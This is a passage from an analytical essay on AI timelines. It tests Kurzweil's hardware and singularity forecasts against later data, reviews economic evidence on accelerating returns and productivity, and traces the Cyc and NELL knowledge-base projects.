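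The fitted formula reaches $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second for \$1,000 in late 2023. The same amount would cost one cent in 2037. By 2049, \$1,000 would buy $2 \times 10^{26}$ calculations per second, enough for ten billion brains. The 2005 appendix rounds the estimate for one brain to $10^{16}$ and keeps all three dates. It also estimates $10^{19}$ for a simulation that includes the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. Under the formula, that thousandfold increase delays cheap hardware only to 2031, because the doubling time keeps getting shorter. With a steady doubling time of 16 months, the delay would be 13 years.

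Kurzweil's dates also include an allowance for the simple calculations that a neural network performs, which he counted from 2000 onwards. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations, especially on partly analogue chips. Without this allowance, the 2023 date moves to late 2029. It is unclear where the allowance enters the calculation, because the fitted formula runs smoothly through 2000 with no hundredfold jump.

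Human-level AI in 2029 would require more than the cheap hardware of the early 2020s, and Kurzweil said the software mattered more. In his 2005 book, he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s and computers that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.

Of Kurzweil's two routes to the software, the one he found most compelling was to scan the brain and copy its methods. He argued that the genome holds so little information that the brain's initial design must fit into about 100 million bytes, so engineers would not have to understand every connection separately. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument about timing: the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and working models followed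 soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that this shows only that understanding grows fast in some sense. Kurzweil never compared that growth with the growth in hardware or calculated how many years the remaining work would take. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially at all. The schedule was also tight by Kurzweil's own estimates, since he expected the scanning method he considered most practical, tiny robots in the brain's capillaries, to arrive around 2030.

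Kurzweil's other route was to train large neural networks to read. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, after which people could have them work through the world's literature. That is much closer to how AI developed. In the 2024 book he attributes the success of neural networks to hardware, which by the mid-2010s had made enough computing and training examples affordable. He was right that software would follow from cheap computing, but the route he preferred has contributed little to it.

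The 2045 date has weaker support. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, \$1,000 buys $10^{17}$ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends \$1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new hardware then adds

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^3} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26}$$

calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s \$1,000 buys $10^{26}$, so a year's production is a billion times larger than that. Kurzweil put the Singularity there because he thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts could find no reason why a billion should be the threshold, or why matching all of humanity every year would fail to be disruptive.

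The argument also requires very fast growth. Going from $10^{17}$ to $10^{26}$ between about 2032 and 2045 takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. Even the fitted formula does not reach $10^{26}$ until 2049. At one doubling every 16 months, growth would not reach it until the 2070s.

### How fast hardware has improved since

In 2015 Dettmers challenged both Kurzweil's estimate for the brain and his assumed growth in computing. The growth assumption can now be checked. Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His fitted formula predicts an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period, so growth was very fast but fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 20.

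Kurzweil's later figures also make it possible to check whether growth is still accelerating. The figure for the gain since 1939 comes from remarks quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work that runs to 2025. The other two figures come from the 2024 book.

| Period | Gain in computing per dollar | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 to about 2025 | 75 quadrillion | 18 months |
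| 1969 to 2016 | 2.8 billion | 18 months |
| 2005 to 2023 | 11,200 | 16 months |

The doubling time has hardly changed. *Will our children become cyborgs?* fitted a line to the new chart and obtained nearly the same result, 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18.4 months. Genewein and colleagues estimate a slower rate of one doubling every 20 or 21 months. None of these figures supports the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported for 2000, or the eleven-month doubling that his formula gives for 2023.

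In 2001 Kurzweil emphasised that his points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart. His 2024 book instead describes a "roughly straight line", and he called it "absolutely straight" in a Science Friday interview about the book. The new chart begins in 1939, so it leaves out most of the slow early period that helped to bend the old one. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is still exponential growth, so much of the law survives, but the second level of growth, in which rising investment keeps shortening the doubling time, is no longer visible in his data.

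The formula can be checked against the level of computing as well as its growth. For 2020 it gives about $10^{15}$ calculations per second for \$1,000. By Carlsmith's figures, the V100 graphics processor provided about $10^{13}$ for \$1,000 that year, roughly a hundred times less.

Kurzweil's allowance for neural calculations is about the size of that gap but doesn't explain it. The V100 reaches its top speed only on 16-bit numbers, the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. It runs about an eighth as fast on the 32-bit numbers common in other scientific work. Specialising in neural calculations therefore made them about eight times cheaper on this chip, where Kurzweil had expected a factor of at least 100. The V100 figure is also a peak speed, so it understates the shortfall. *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that the last two points on his 2024 chart represent Google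 chips that customers can only rent. Those points are uncertain because the chips' purchase prices are estimates.

If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months from the V100's level, hardware that performs $10^{16}$ calculations per second would cost \$1,000 in about 2033. At Genewein and colleagues' rate, it would reach that price in about 2037. Kurzweil had predicted 2023.

Supercomputers kept closer to his schedule. Japan's K computer passed $10^{16}$ FLOP/s in 2011, a year after he expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power. As with Moravec's forecast, human-level AI never had to run on a \$1,000 machine, so the late arrival of cheap hardware counts against the law more than against the 2029 date.

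### The revised estimate and the date in 2026

Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps the dates 2029 and 2045 but lowers the computing requirement. *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that he estimates $10^{14}$ calculations per second for the brain, which is a hundredth of his 2005 figure and equal to Moravec's. If that is too low, he expects computers to be able to simulate the proteins in every neuron soon afterwards.

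The lower requirement almost exactly offsets the slower hardware growth. Based on the V100's price in 2020, \$1,000 should buy $10^{14}$ calculations per second by some point between 2024 and 2026, close to the original date of 2023. There are good independent grounds for a lower estimate, including Carlsmith's work. But the forecast kept its date even though growth fell short by a factor of 20 and the requirement dropped by a factor of 100, so it did not really depend on the precise growth curve.

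Kurzweil also describes 2045 in a way that requires less computing. He now writes that by then people will connect their brains to computers and expand their intelligence "many millions-fold". Suppose that $10^{14}$ calculations per second cost \$1,000 in 2026. If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, the equivalent of a million brains would cost about \$50,000 in 2045, and at Genewein and colleagues' slower rate about \$450,000. Steady growth would be enough to provide that much computing. It would not establish that anyone could connect such a machine to a brain, or that doing so would make a person a million times more intelligent.

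Kurzweil has also changed what he predicts for 2029. In 1999 he predicted that AI would pass the Turing test, and he has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than most versions of the test use. In the 2024 book he expects AI to exceed the best people in most fields by the time it passes the test. More recently he has defined AGI as expert performance across thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them, which is a much higher standard than conversation that seems human.

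Kurzweil still predicts 2029. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on the *Moonshots* podcast rejecting Elon Musk's forecast of 2026. He expected many things to resemble AGI, but said "we really won't be convinced in 2026" and thought 2027 or 2028 was perhaps possible. In September 2026, itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he stood by both 2029 and 2045.

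In *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that Stanford held a conference on his prediction in 2000, where about 80% of several hundred AI experts agreed that AGI would come but expected it to take a hundred years. His date now seems cautious compared with some others, including those of the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters start from AI's measured effect on research and do not use the law of accelerating returns.

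## Economic and statistical tests of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's model assumes that people add to their knowledge of computers in exact proportion to what they already know, and even a small departure from that proportion makes a large difference over a few decades. Economists have looked for this kind of feedback in data on research spending, prices and productivity.

### The feedback equation

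Let $W$ be a stock of knowledge that feeds its own growth:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = kW^p$$

The constant $k$ sets the pace, and $p$ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. If $p = 1$, doubling the stock doubles the rate at which people add to it. This is Kurzweil's model without growth in spending, and it gives ordinary exponential growth, $W = W_0e^{kt}$. For any other value of $p$, the solution is

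$$W = \left[W_0^{\,1-p} + (1-p)kt\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

The growth rate in percentage terms is $kW^{p-1}$. If $p$ is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates, so $W$ keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If $p$ is above 1, the rate rises, and $W$ becomes infinite at

$$t^* = \frac{W_0^{\,1-p}}{(p-1)k}$$

In the table, $W$ starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years.

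| Years from the start | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 32 | 368 |
| 14 | 30 | 128 | about 44 million |
| 20 | 77 | 1,024 | no finite value |
| 40 | 764 | about 1 million | no finite value |

With $p = 1.2$, $W$ blows up after 14.4 years. With $p = 0.8$, $W$ is only slightly below the exponential after five years, but about 1,400 times smaller after forty.

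### How many researchers an exponential needs

The equation leaves out the people who do the research. Many economic models include them by assuming that technology $A$ grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers $S$. A fixed number of researchers could then sustain exponential growth forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this does not fit the United States, where research effort had grown enormously while economic growth had stayed steady or slowed. Jones used a more general equation, which in its simplest form is

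$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta S A^{\phi}$$

If $S$ is constant, this is the feedback equation with $p = \phi$. If $\phi$ is below 1, a fixed research workforce produces slower and slower percentage growth. To keep technology growing at a steady rate $g$, the workforce has to grow at the rate $(1-\phi)g$.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research it took to keep growth going. The paper defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For Moore's law, it treated the density of transistors on a chip as growing at a constant 35% a year since 1971. To measure research, it added up the relevant spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers, then divided by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired,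 not a headcount, because the spending includes equipment.

This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the factor was 8. For Intel alone it was 347, but Intel was a tiny company in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

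They found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

Whether ideas have become harder to find depends partly on what counts as an idea. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* found it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. It argued that chips had become tens of millions of times denser, so there was no reason to expect the next doubling to take the same effort as the first. The figures for 1971 to 2014 imply that the number of transistors added to a chip per unit of research effort rose about 165,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential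 growth is getting harder to achieve. That question is the relevant one for Kurzweil's law, which concerns percentage growth.

Their figures also imply that $\phi$ is about 0.8, because research effort on chips grew about 0.19 times as fast as chip density, and this ratio equals $1-\phi$. The first column of results in the table above therefore shows roughly what would have happened if the industry had kept research effort at its 1971 level. After forty years, chips would have been about 760 times denser instead of a million times denser.

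The feedback is much weaker in the economy as a whole. William Nordhaus (2015) put US productivity growth since 1949 at 1.3% a year in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year over a somewhat longer period. Together, these rates imply a $\phi$ of about −2.3.

### Rising inputs and automated research

Defenders of acceleration can accept all of these figures. Growth that requires more and more researchers is still exponential as long as the number of researchers keeps rising, as it did for Moore's law for more than forty years. Kurzweil included rising investment in his law of accelerating returns.

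AI now depends on very fast growth in spending, which can't last long. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in spending on computing hardware at 2.5 times a year. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated that US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or \$840 billion a year. If that investment grew 2.5 times a year, in four years it would nearly equal the whole of today's GDP. Brookings' *The \$10 trillion question* reports a projection of much slower growth, with the buildout averaging 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. Unless AI makes the economy itself much larger, most of the growth after the next few years will have to come from better chips and algorithms.

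A stronger reply is that AI could do the research. Suppose computers supply all the research labour, and that the amount they supply is proportional to the technology, so that $S = cA$. Jones's equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta c A^{1+\phi}$$

The exponent has risen by 1. For chips it goes from 0.8 to 1.8, well into the range that produces a blow-up. If the computers start by doing as much research as people do now, and density is doubling every two years, the formula gives infinite density after 3.6 years. For the whole economy the exponent rises only to −1.3, so growth still slows.

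The difference comes from how much extra research each doubling requires. Each doubling of chip density took only about 14% more research effort than the one before, so if it also doubled the supply of research, there would be far more than enough for the next doubling. For the productivity of the whole economy, each doubling took about ten times as much effort as the one before, so a doubled supply would fall well short.

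This calculation describes an extreme case, in which computers replace every researcher at once and new designs go into use without waiting for new factories. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number produces less than twice as many new ideas. That would slow the growth, but it would not change whether chips or the whole economy fall into the explosive range, because the historical data reflect the same duplication. Partial automation is a more serious complication because, as Genewein and colleagues note, tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks.

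As research productivity has fallen, people have had to do more and more research to sustain exponential growth. This history does not rule out an acceleration, because the effect of AI depends on how much of that research it can take over. The speedups that AI companies now measure among their own staff are more direct evidence of that effect than the history of chips.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

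Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the whole US economy. He defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year. Cheap computing does not guarantee fast growth, because people also need food, energy and physical labour. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, and the growth rate of the economy approaches that of the information sector. If it is below 1, information takes a shrinking share, and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering.

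Even an elasticity above 1 can take a long time to have much effect. In one example, Nordhaus set it at 1.25 and assumed that computers get 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods. Their share of consumption then rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade, almost exactly as it did in the United States after 2000. At that pace, computers would reach half of consumption after roughly 150 years.

The speed of the price decline matters just as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. With the same elasticity and a starting share of 2%, a good whose price fell fourfold a year would reach half of consumption in about 11 years. The elasticity probably would not stay at 1.25 throughout, but the example shows how much Nordhaus's long delays depend on prices falling at ordinary rates.

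Nordhaus then modelled production. He held the workforce constant, let information capital (such as computers and software) improve by 10% a year and again used an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, although workers received a shrinking share of total income. He took six tests from this model and added one for consumer spending.

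| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper fastest | It shifted slightly away from them | None |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It slowed slightly after 1949 | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose about 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
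| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | None |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | It fell slowly relative to output | None |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | It rose from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | More than 100 years away |
| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | None |

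For the two positive results, he extended the trend until the share reached 80%, the level at which growth in his simulation passed 20% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near, but called this conclusion tentative and suggested repeating the tests as new data came in.

Some people in Silicon Valley argued that official statistics missed the benefits of free digital services. Nordhaus estimated that Americans' personal time on the internet was worth about 0.7% of GDP in 2015. Leaving that value out would have lowered measured productivity growth by only 0.04 percentage points a year.

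A bigger limitation is the kind of acceleration Nordhaus tested for. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth in his model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. In it, computers improve at a fixed 10% a year and gradually take over production. If AI instead began to speed up research, the tests would not detect it until the results had spread widely enough to affect national statistics. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very specific model of technological change. The tests are good evidence that computing had not transformed the economy by 2015, but much weaker evidence for a date around 2100.

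### The economy in 2026

AI is far more capable than it was when Nordhaus wrote, yet its effect on productivity is still hard to see. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because he assumed that American companies import 75% of what they buy for data centres. Including the effect of the rise in the stock market brings the total to 0.6%. Both effects come from higher spending, whereas a singularity would have to come from higher productivity. Furman thought there were signs of AI raising productivity, but called them "debatable and not large".

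In a Chinese news report by 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman estimated that US output per hour had grown 2.1% a year since late 2019. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total. He favoured a forecast of about 2.5% growth a year, compared with the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hoped for.

Other studies found even less of an effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concluded that the recent pickup in productivity probably came from factors that predated the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* found that the apparent technology boom disappeared after adjusting for the business cycle. Nordhaus's productivity test therefore still gives a negative result.

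His test of information capital now looks more positive than it did. By Furman's figures, computers, communications equipment and data centres make up about 13% of private investment, and the rest of private investment has shrunk relative to GDP. But companies may be investing for gains that never arrive. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculated that the investment projected through 2027 implies a possible boom in which productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. A gain that large in one industry could justify the spending without an economic singularity.

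The economist John Quiggin has applied an argument like Nordhaus's to the current boom. He first made it in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. If people buy more than twice as much computing when its price halves, its share of the economy grows, and much of the economy could eventually improve at the pace of Moore's law. If they buy less than twice as much, computing becomes almost free and growth elsewhere continues as before. Steady growth of around 3% a year requires people to buy very close to twice as much each time the price halves, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

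He suggested that demand might stay there if most problems are like weather forecasting, where each improvement of the same size takes several times more computing than the last. In 2005 he thought demand was slightly above the line.

In October 2026, Quiggin reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thought it already contained the analysis economists needed for the debate about AI and growth. The following month, *The singularity and the knife-edge* described two possible outcomes. In one, superintelligent agents would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. In the other, AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others largely unaffected, and most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. Quiggin found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but added that nobody could be sure.

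This is weak evidence about when human-level AI will exist because, according to Furman, most companies had not yet adopted AI on a large scale, and only perhaps a tenth had worked out how to get large gains from it. Weak productivity growth is, however, evidence against the claim that cheaper computing quickly accelerates the whole economy. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports estimates of AI's effect ranging from a few percent of GDP over a decade to considerably more if AI improves the innovation process itself. The exponent in the feedback equation depends on the same uncertain effect of AI on innovation.

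### How far a trend can miss

Forecasters who extend a technology trend also need to know how large their errors are likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated this from the costs of 53 technologies. Starting from earlier years, they forecast later costs using only the data then available and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

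$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. Costs do not return to the old trend line after a shock, so every later value starts from the new level. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation $K$, and the forecaster estimates $\mu$ from $m$ years of data, the variance of the error after $\tau$ years is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

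The $\tau$ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in estimating the slope, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in one year tend to continue into the next, which makes the forecast errors larger.

Suppose that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, that $K$ is 0.3 and that the forecaster has 40 years of data. A typical ten-year forecast misses by a factor of 2.9, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 5.2, equivalent to about 2.3 and 3.6 years of progress. Misjudging the computing power needed for human-level AI by a factor of 1,000 would shift the forecast date by 15 years. If the trend holds, noise in hardware prices is therefore a fairly small part of the uncertainty.

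The technologies' trends also differ greatly, which is a problem for any general law of accelerating returns. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive since the first commercial plants, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. However, Farmer and Lafond cite studies finding that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

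Kurzweil's accelerating formula overshot the actual growth in computing per dollar from 2005 to 2023 by a factor of about 20. In 2005, Quiggin gave the usual doubling time for processing power as eighteen months to two years. Applied to computing per dollar, steady growth at the eighteen-month rate would have produced a rise of about 4,100-fold, which is too low by a factor of 2.7, and the two-year rate would have produced 512-fold, too low by a factor of 22. Lengthening the assumed doubling time from eighteen months to two years therefore makes a steady forecast about as inaccurate as Kurzweil's.

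## Cyc and the plan to teach a machine common knowledge by hand

Robin Hanson asked Moravec why the knowledge a mind needs should accumulate as fast as computers improve. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already offered an answer, which was that people would type in enough of that knowledge for the machine to learn the rest. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. He used "common sense" to mean what everyone knows about people, objects and events.

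### Why knowledge came first

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, set out the reasoning in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, presented at a conference in 1987 and published in a journal in 1991. They argued that a program does a hard task well mainly because of what it knows about it, and that clever general methods of reasoning add much less.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Its builders started in 1965 by asking chemists how they did this. For one chemical formula, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge cut it to about a million. Rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement then left a single candidate. A computer 43 million times faster could have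 searched all the structures blindly, and Lenat and Feigenbaum thought such a machine might be possible by 1995.

Expert systems like Dendral failed badly outside their specialities. A program for diagnosing skin disease might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field, so Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a machine would need very broad knowledge too.

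Lenat had also seen two of his own learning programs stop making discoveries. AM applied a few hundred rules of thumb to 100 simple mathematical concepts, and its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. He had expected computing time to be the limit, but decided that both programs had started with too little knowledge. People learn things close to what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing has very little to build on.

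### A forecast in three stages

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a three-stage programme for the next three decades. People would first enter a large amount of common knowledge by hand. Once the machine knew enough to understand ordinary text, it would learn faster by reading. When it knew what humanity knows, it would have to do its own research. They thought the first two stages might take about a decade each and would produce a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge".

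This is a claim of accelerating returns. If $W$ is the knowledge in the machine, $h$ is the rate at which people add to it and $rW$ is the rate at which the machine learns by itself, a simple version is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = h + rW$$

At first, most knowledge is entered by hand, and $W$ grows linearly. Once $W$ passes $h/r$, the machine adds knowledge faster than people do, and growth becomes exponential. But nobody had measured $r$. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that every program so far was at the flat left end of the learning curve, so they had no data on where it would start to rise.

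Instead, they estimated how much a person knows. An encyclopaedia of 30,000 articles, with 30 concepts for each, gave 900,000. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky's guess of four new long-term memories an hour, over the roughly 200,000 hours of childhood and youth, gave 800,000. They settled on about a million concepts and thought 20–50% would be enough. They knew counting neurons and synapses gave far larger numbers, but thought it was unclear how the brain stored memories in them. Building a knowledge base of under a million concepts would take about 200 person-years, \$50 million and a decade.

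When people enter knowledge at a constant rate, a project expected to take a decade will take a century if it needs ten times as much knowledge as estimated. The same error would shift a forecast based on exponentially improving hardware much less.

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) wrote that Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he thought, letting the machine learn mostly on its own would take less effort than entering knowledge by hand. He jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994. He also reported that each new fact was taking less work to enter because the staff could build it from existing concepts.

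These dates were partly a plan. Lenat and Feigenbaum described the evidence that the programme could be finished by 2000 as only "suggestive". In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) recalled starting the project "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try".

### How Cyc works

Lenat's staff looked for facts that writers leave out because readers already know them. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaced "head", "its" would refer to the barn, with no change in grammar.

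To get this right, a program needs to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff generalised such facts as far as they could before entering them, so that the rule about horses became a rule about animals. In simplified notation, the program needs

$$\text{Horse}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Animal}(x)$$
$$\text{Animal}(x) \Rightarrow \text{HasHead}(x)$$
$$\text{Barn}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\text{HasHead}(x)$$

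where $\neg$ means "not". Suppose that "its" refers to the barn. The sentence then implies that the barn has a head, which contradicts the third rule. If "its" refers to the horse, the first two rules supply the head and nothing conflicts. Cyc's inference engine, the part that draws conclusions, works in a similar way: it assumes the opposite of a possible answer and looks for a contradiction.

General rules greatly reduced the number of statements Cyc's staff had to enter by hand. Stating separately that each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing differs from every other would have taken on the order of 100 million rules. The staff instead used the biological classification of species and one rule, which says that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

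Nearly all the rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default. It collects arguments for and against an answer and prefers the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc applies the second rule to a Spaniard living in Vitoria. Long arguments are still risky. If 100 independent steps each hold 99% of the time, all of them hold only about 37% of the time.

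Cyc also assigns each assertion to a context, so the assertion that Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context doesn't conflict with the assertion that there are none in the real-world one. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts for times, places, cultures and people's beliefs.

The hardest problem was speed. Cyc's language can express nearly anything people say, including statements about what one country hopes another believes, but general reasoning in such an expressive language is extremely slow. The staff therefore wrote specialised reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat disclosed that the general reasoner had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly turned it off around 2013.

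In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligence would need no sophisticated new way of controlling reasoning, because reasoning strategies are themselves knowledge. The specialised reasoners partly support this. But when Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team often had to ask human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps, and then write another reasoner. The estimate of a million concepts had left out this extra work.

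### Forty years of entries

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | \$50 million | About \$200 million |
| Entries | 50 million by the end of 1994 | About 1 million in 1995 and 30 million by 2025 |
| Learning mostly by reading | From about 1994 | Had not happened by 2025 |

The final totals for labour, cost and entries come from Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project. They are consistent with Lenat and Marcus's 2,000 person-years and "tens of millions" of assertions. Comparing entry counts is less reliable, because the team changed the language the entries were written in, and Lenat thought exact counts unimportant.

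The totals still allow a rough test of whether existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to add. By 1995, 100 person-years of work had produced about a million assertions, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 1,900 person-years produced about 29 million, or 15,000 per person-year. The total number of assertions grew about thirtyfold while total labour grew twentyfold. If progress is measured by labour instead of time, this corresponds to an exponent $p$ of about 0.12 in the feedback equation, far below the figure of about 0.8 for computer chips.

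Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected the rate of hand entry to stay fairly constant, so this slight improvement doesn't contradict them. They had expected the acceleration to come from reading, but this never happened. In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was moving towards the transition, and he had very high hopes for learning and language understanding over the next ten years. In 2023, he and Marcus still described a process in which people wrote the assertions and checked every one by hand, with some help from software. They admitted that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough. Adding staff didn't help either, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

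Cyc found customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc's developers said it was ready for practical use after 31 years of work. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported that the system had 15 million rules and that the bank Goldman Sachs had already used it for monitoring.

Lenat and Marcus describe a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had found correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, but they were very noisy. Cyc searched for a chain of biological causes that could explain each correlation. A chain might run from a mutation to a protein and, ten steps later, to early osteoporosis. Each chain generally also predicted something researchers could check, such as slightly raised vitamin D. The project shows that hand-written knowledge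 can be useful in a specialised job, but it isn't evidence of progress towards a machine that teaches itself.

Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence and thought the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that developed it, had made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the system's closed design may explain its lukewarm reception by other researchers. This secrecy makes Cyc hard to assess. Yet Cycorp had good reason to use a system that could learn by reading, and by Lenat's account its staff were still writing the assertions.

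Other assessments separate the goal from the method. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, didn't expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but thought that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done".

### Reading without the hand-built stock

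The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), at Carnegie Mellon University, began with Lenat's second stage. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, wanted a program that would run forever, extract facts from the web every day and get better at extracting them. *Never Ending Language Learning*, by team leader Tom Mitchell, lists what the team supplied: a set of categories and relations, about a dozen examples of each, the web itself and occasional corrections. NELL started running on 12 January 2010. In *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell presented this kind of long-term learning as a good path towards strong AI.

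NELL collected facts far faster than Lenat's staff could type them. An early article by the journalist Steve Lohr reported 390,000 facts in 280 categories, with an estimated accuracy of 87%, which implies about 50,000 errors. Errors matter more in a system that learns from its own results, because it can learn a bad pattern from a wrong fact and then use that pattern to find more facts. Mitchell (2015) later reported 120 million beliefs, but these were held with different levels of confidence, so the total is not a count of correct facts and shouldn't be compared with Cyc's 30 million assertions.

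The two projects also collected different kinds of knowledge. A typical belief in NELL was that people serve tea with biscuits. Cyc's staff wrote down that you have to be awake to eat, which hardly anyone states. Lenat and Marcus similarly note that a web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages on related questions and no answer. A program that extracts stated facts will miss much of this unstated knowledge however long it runs.

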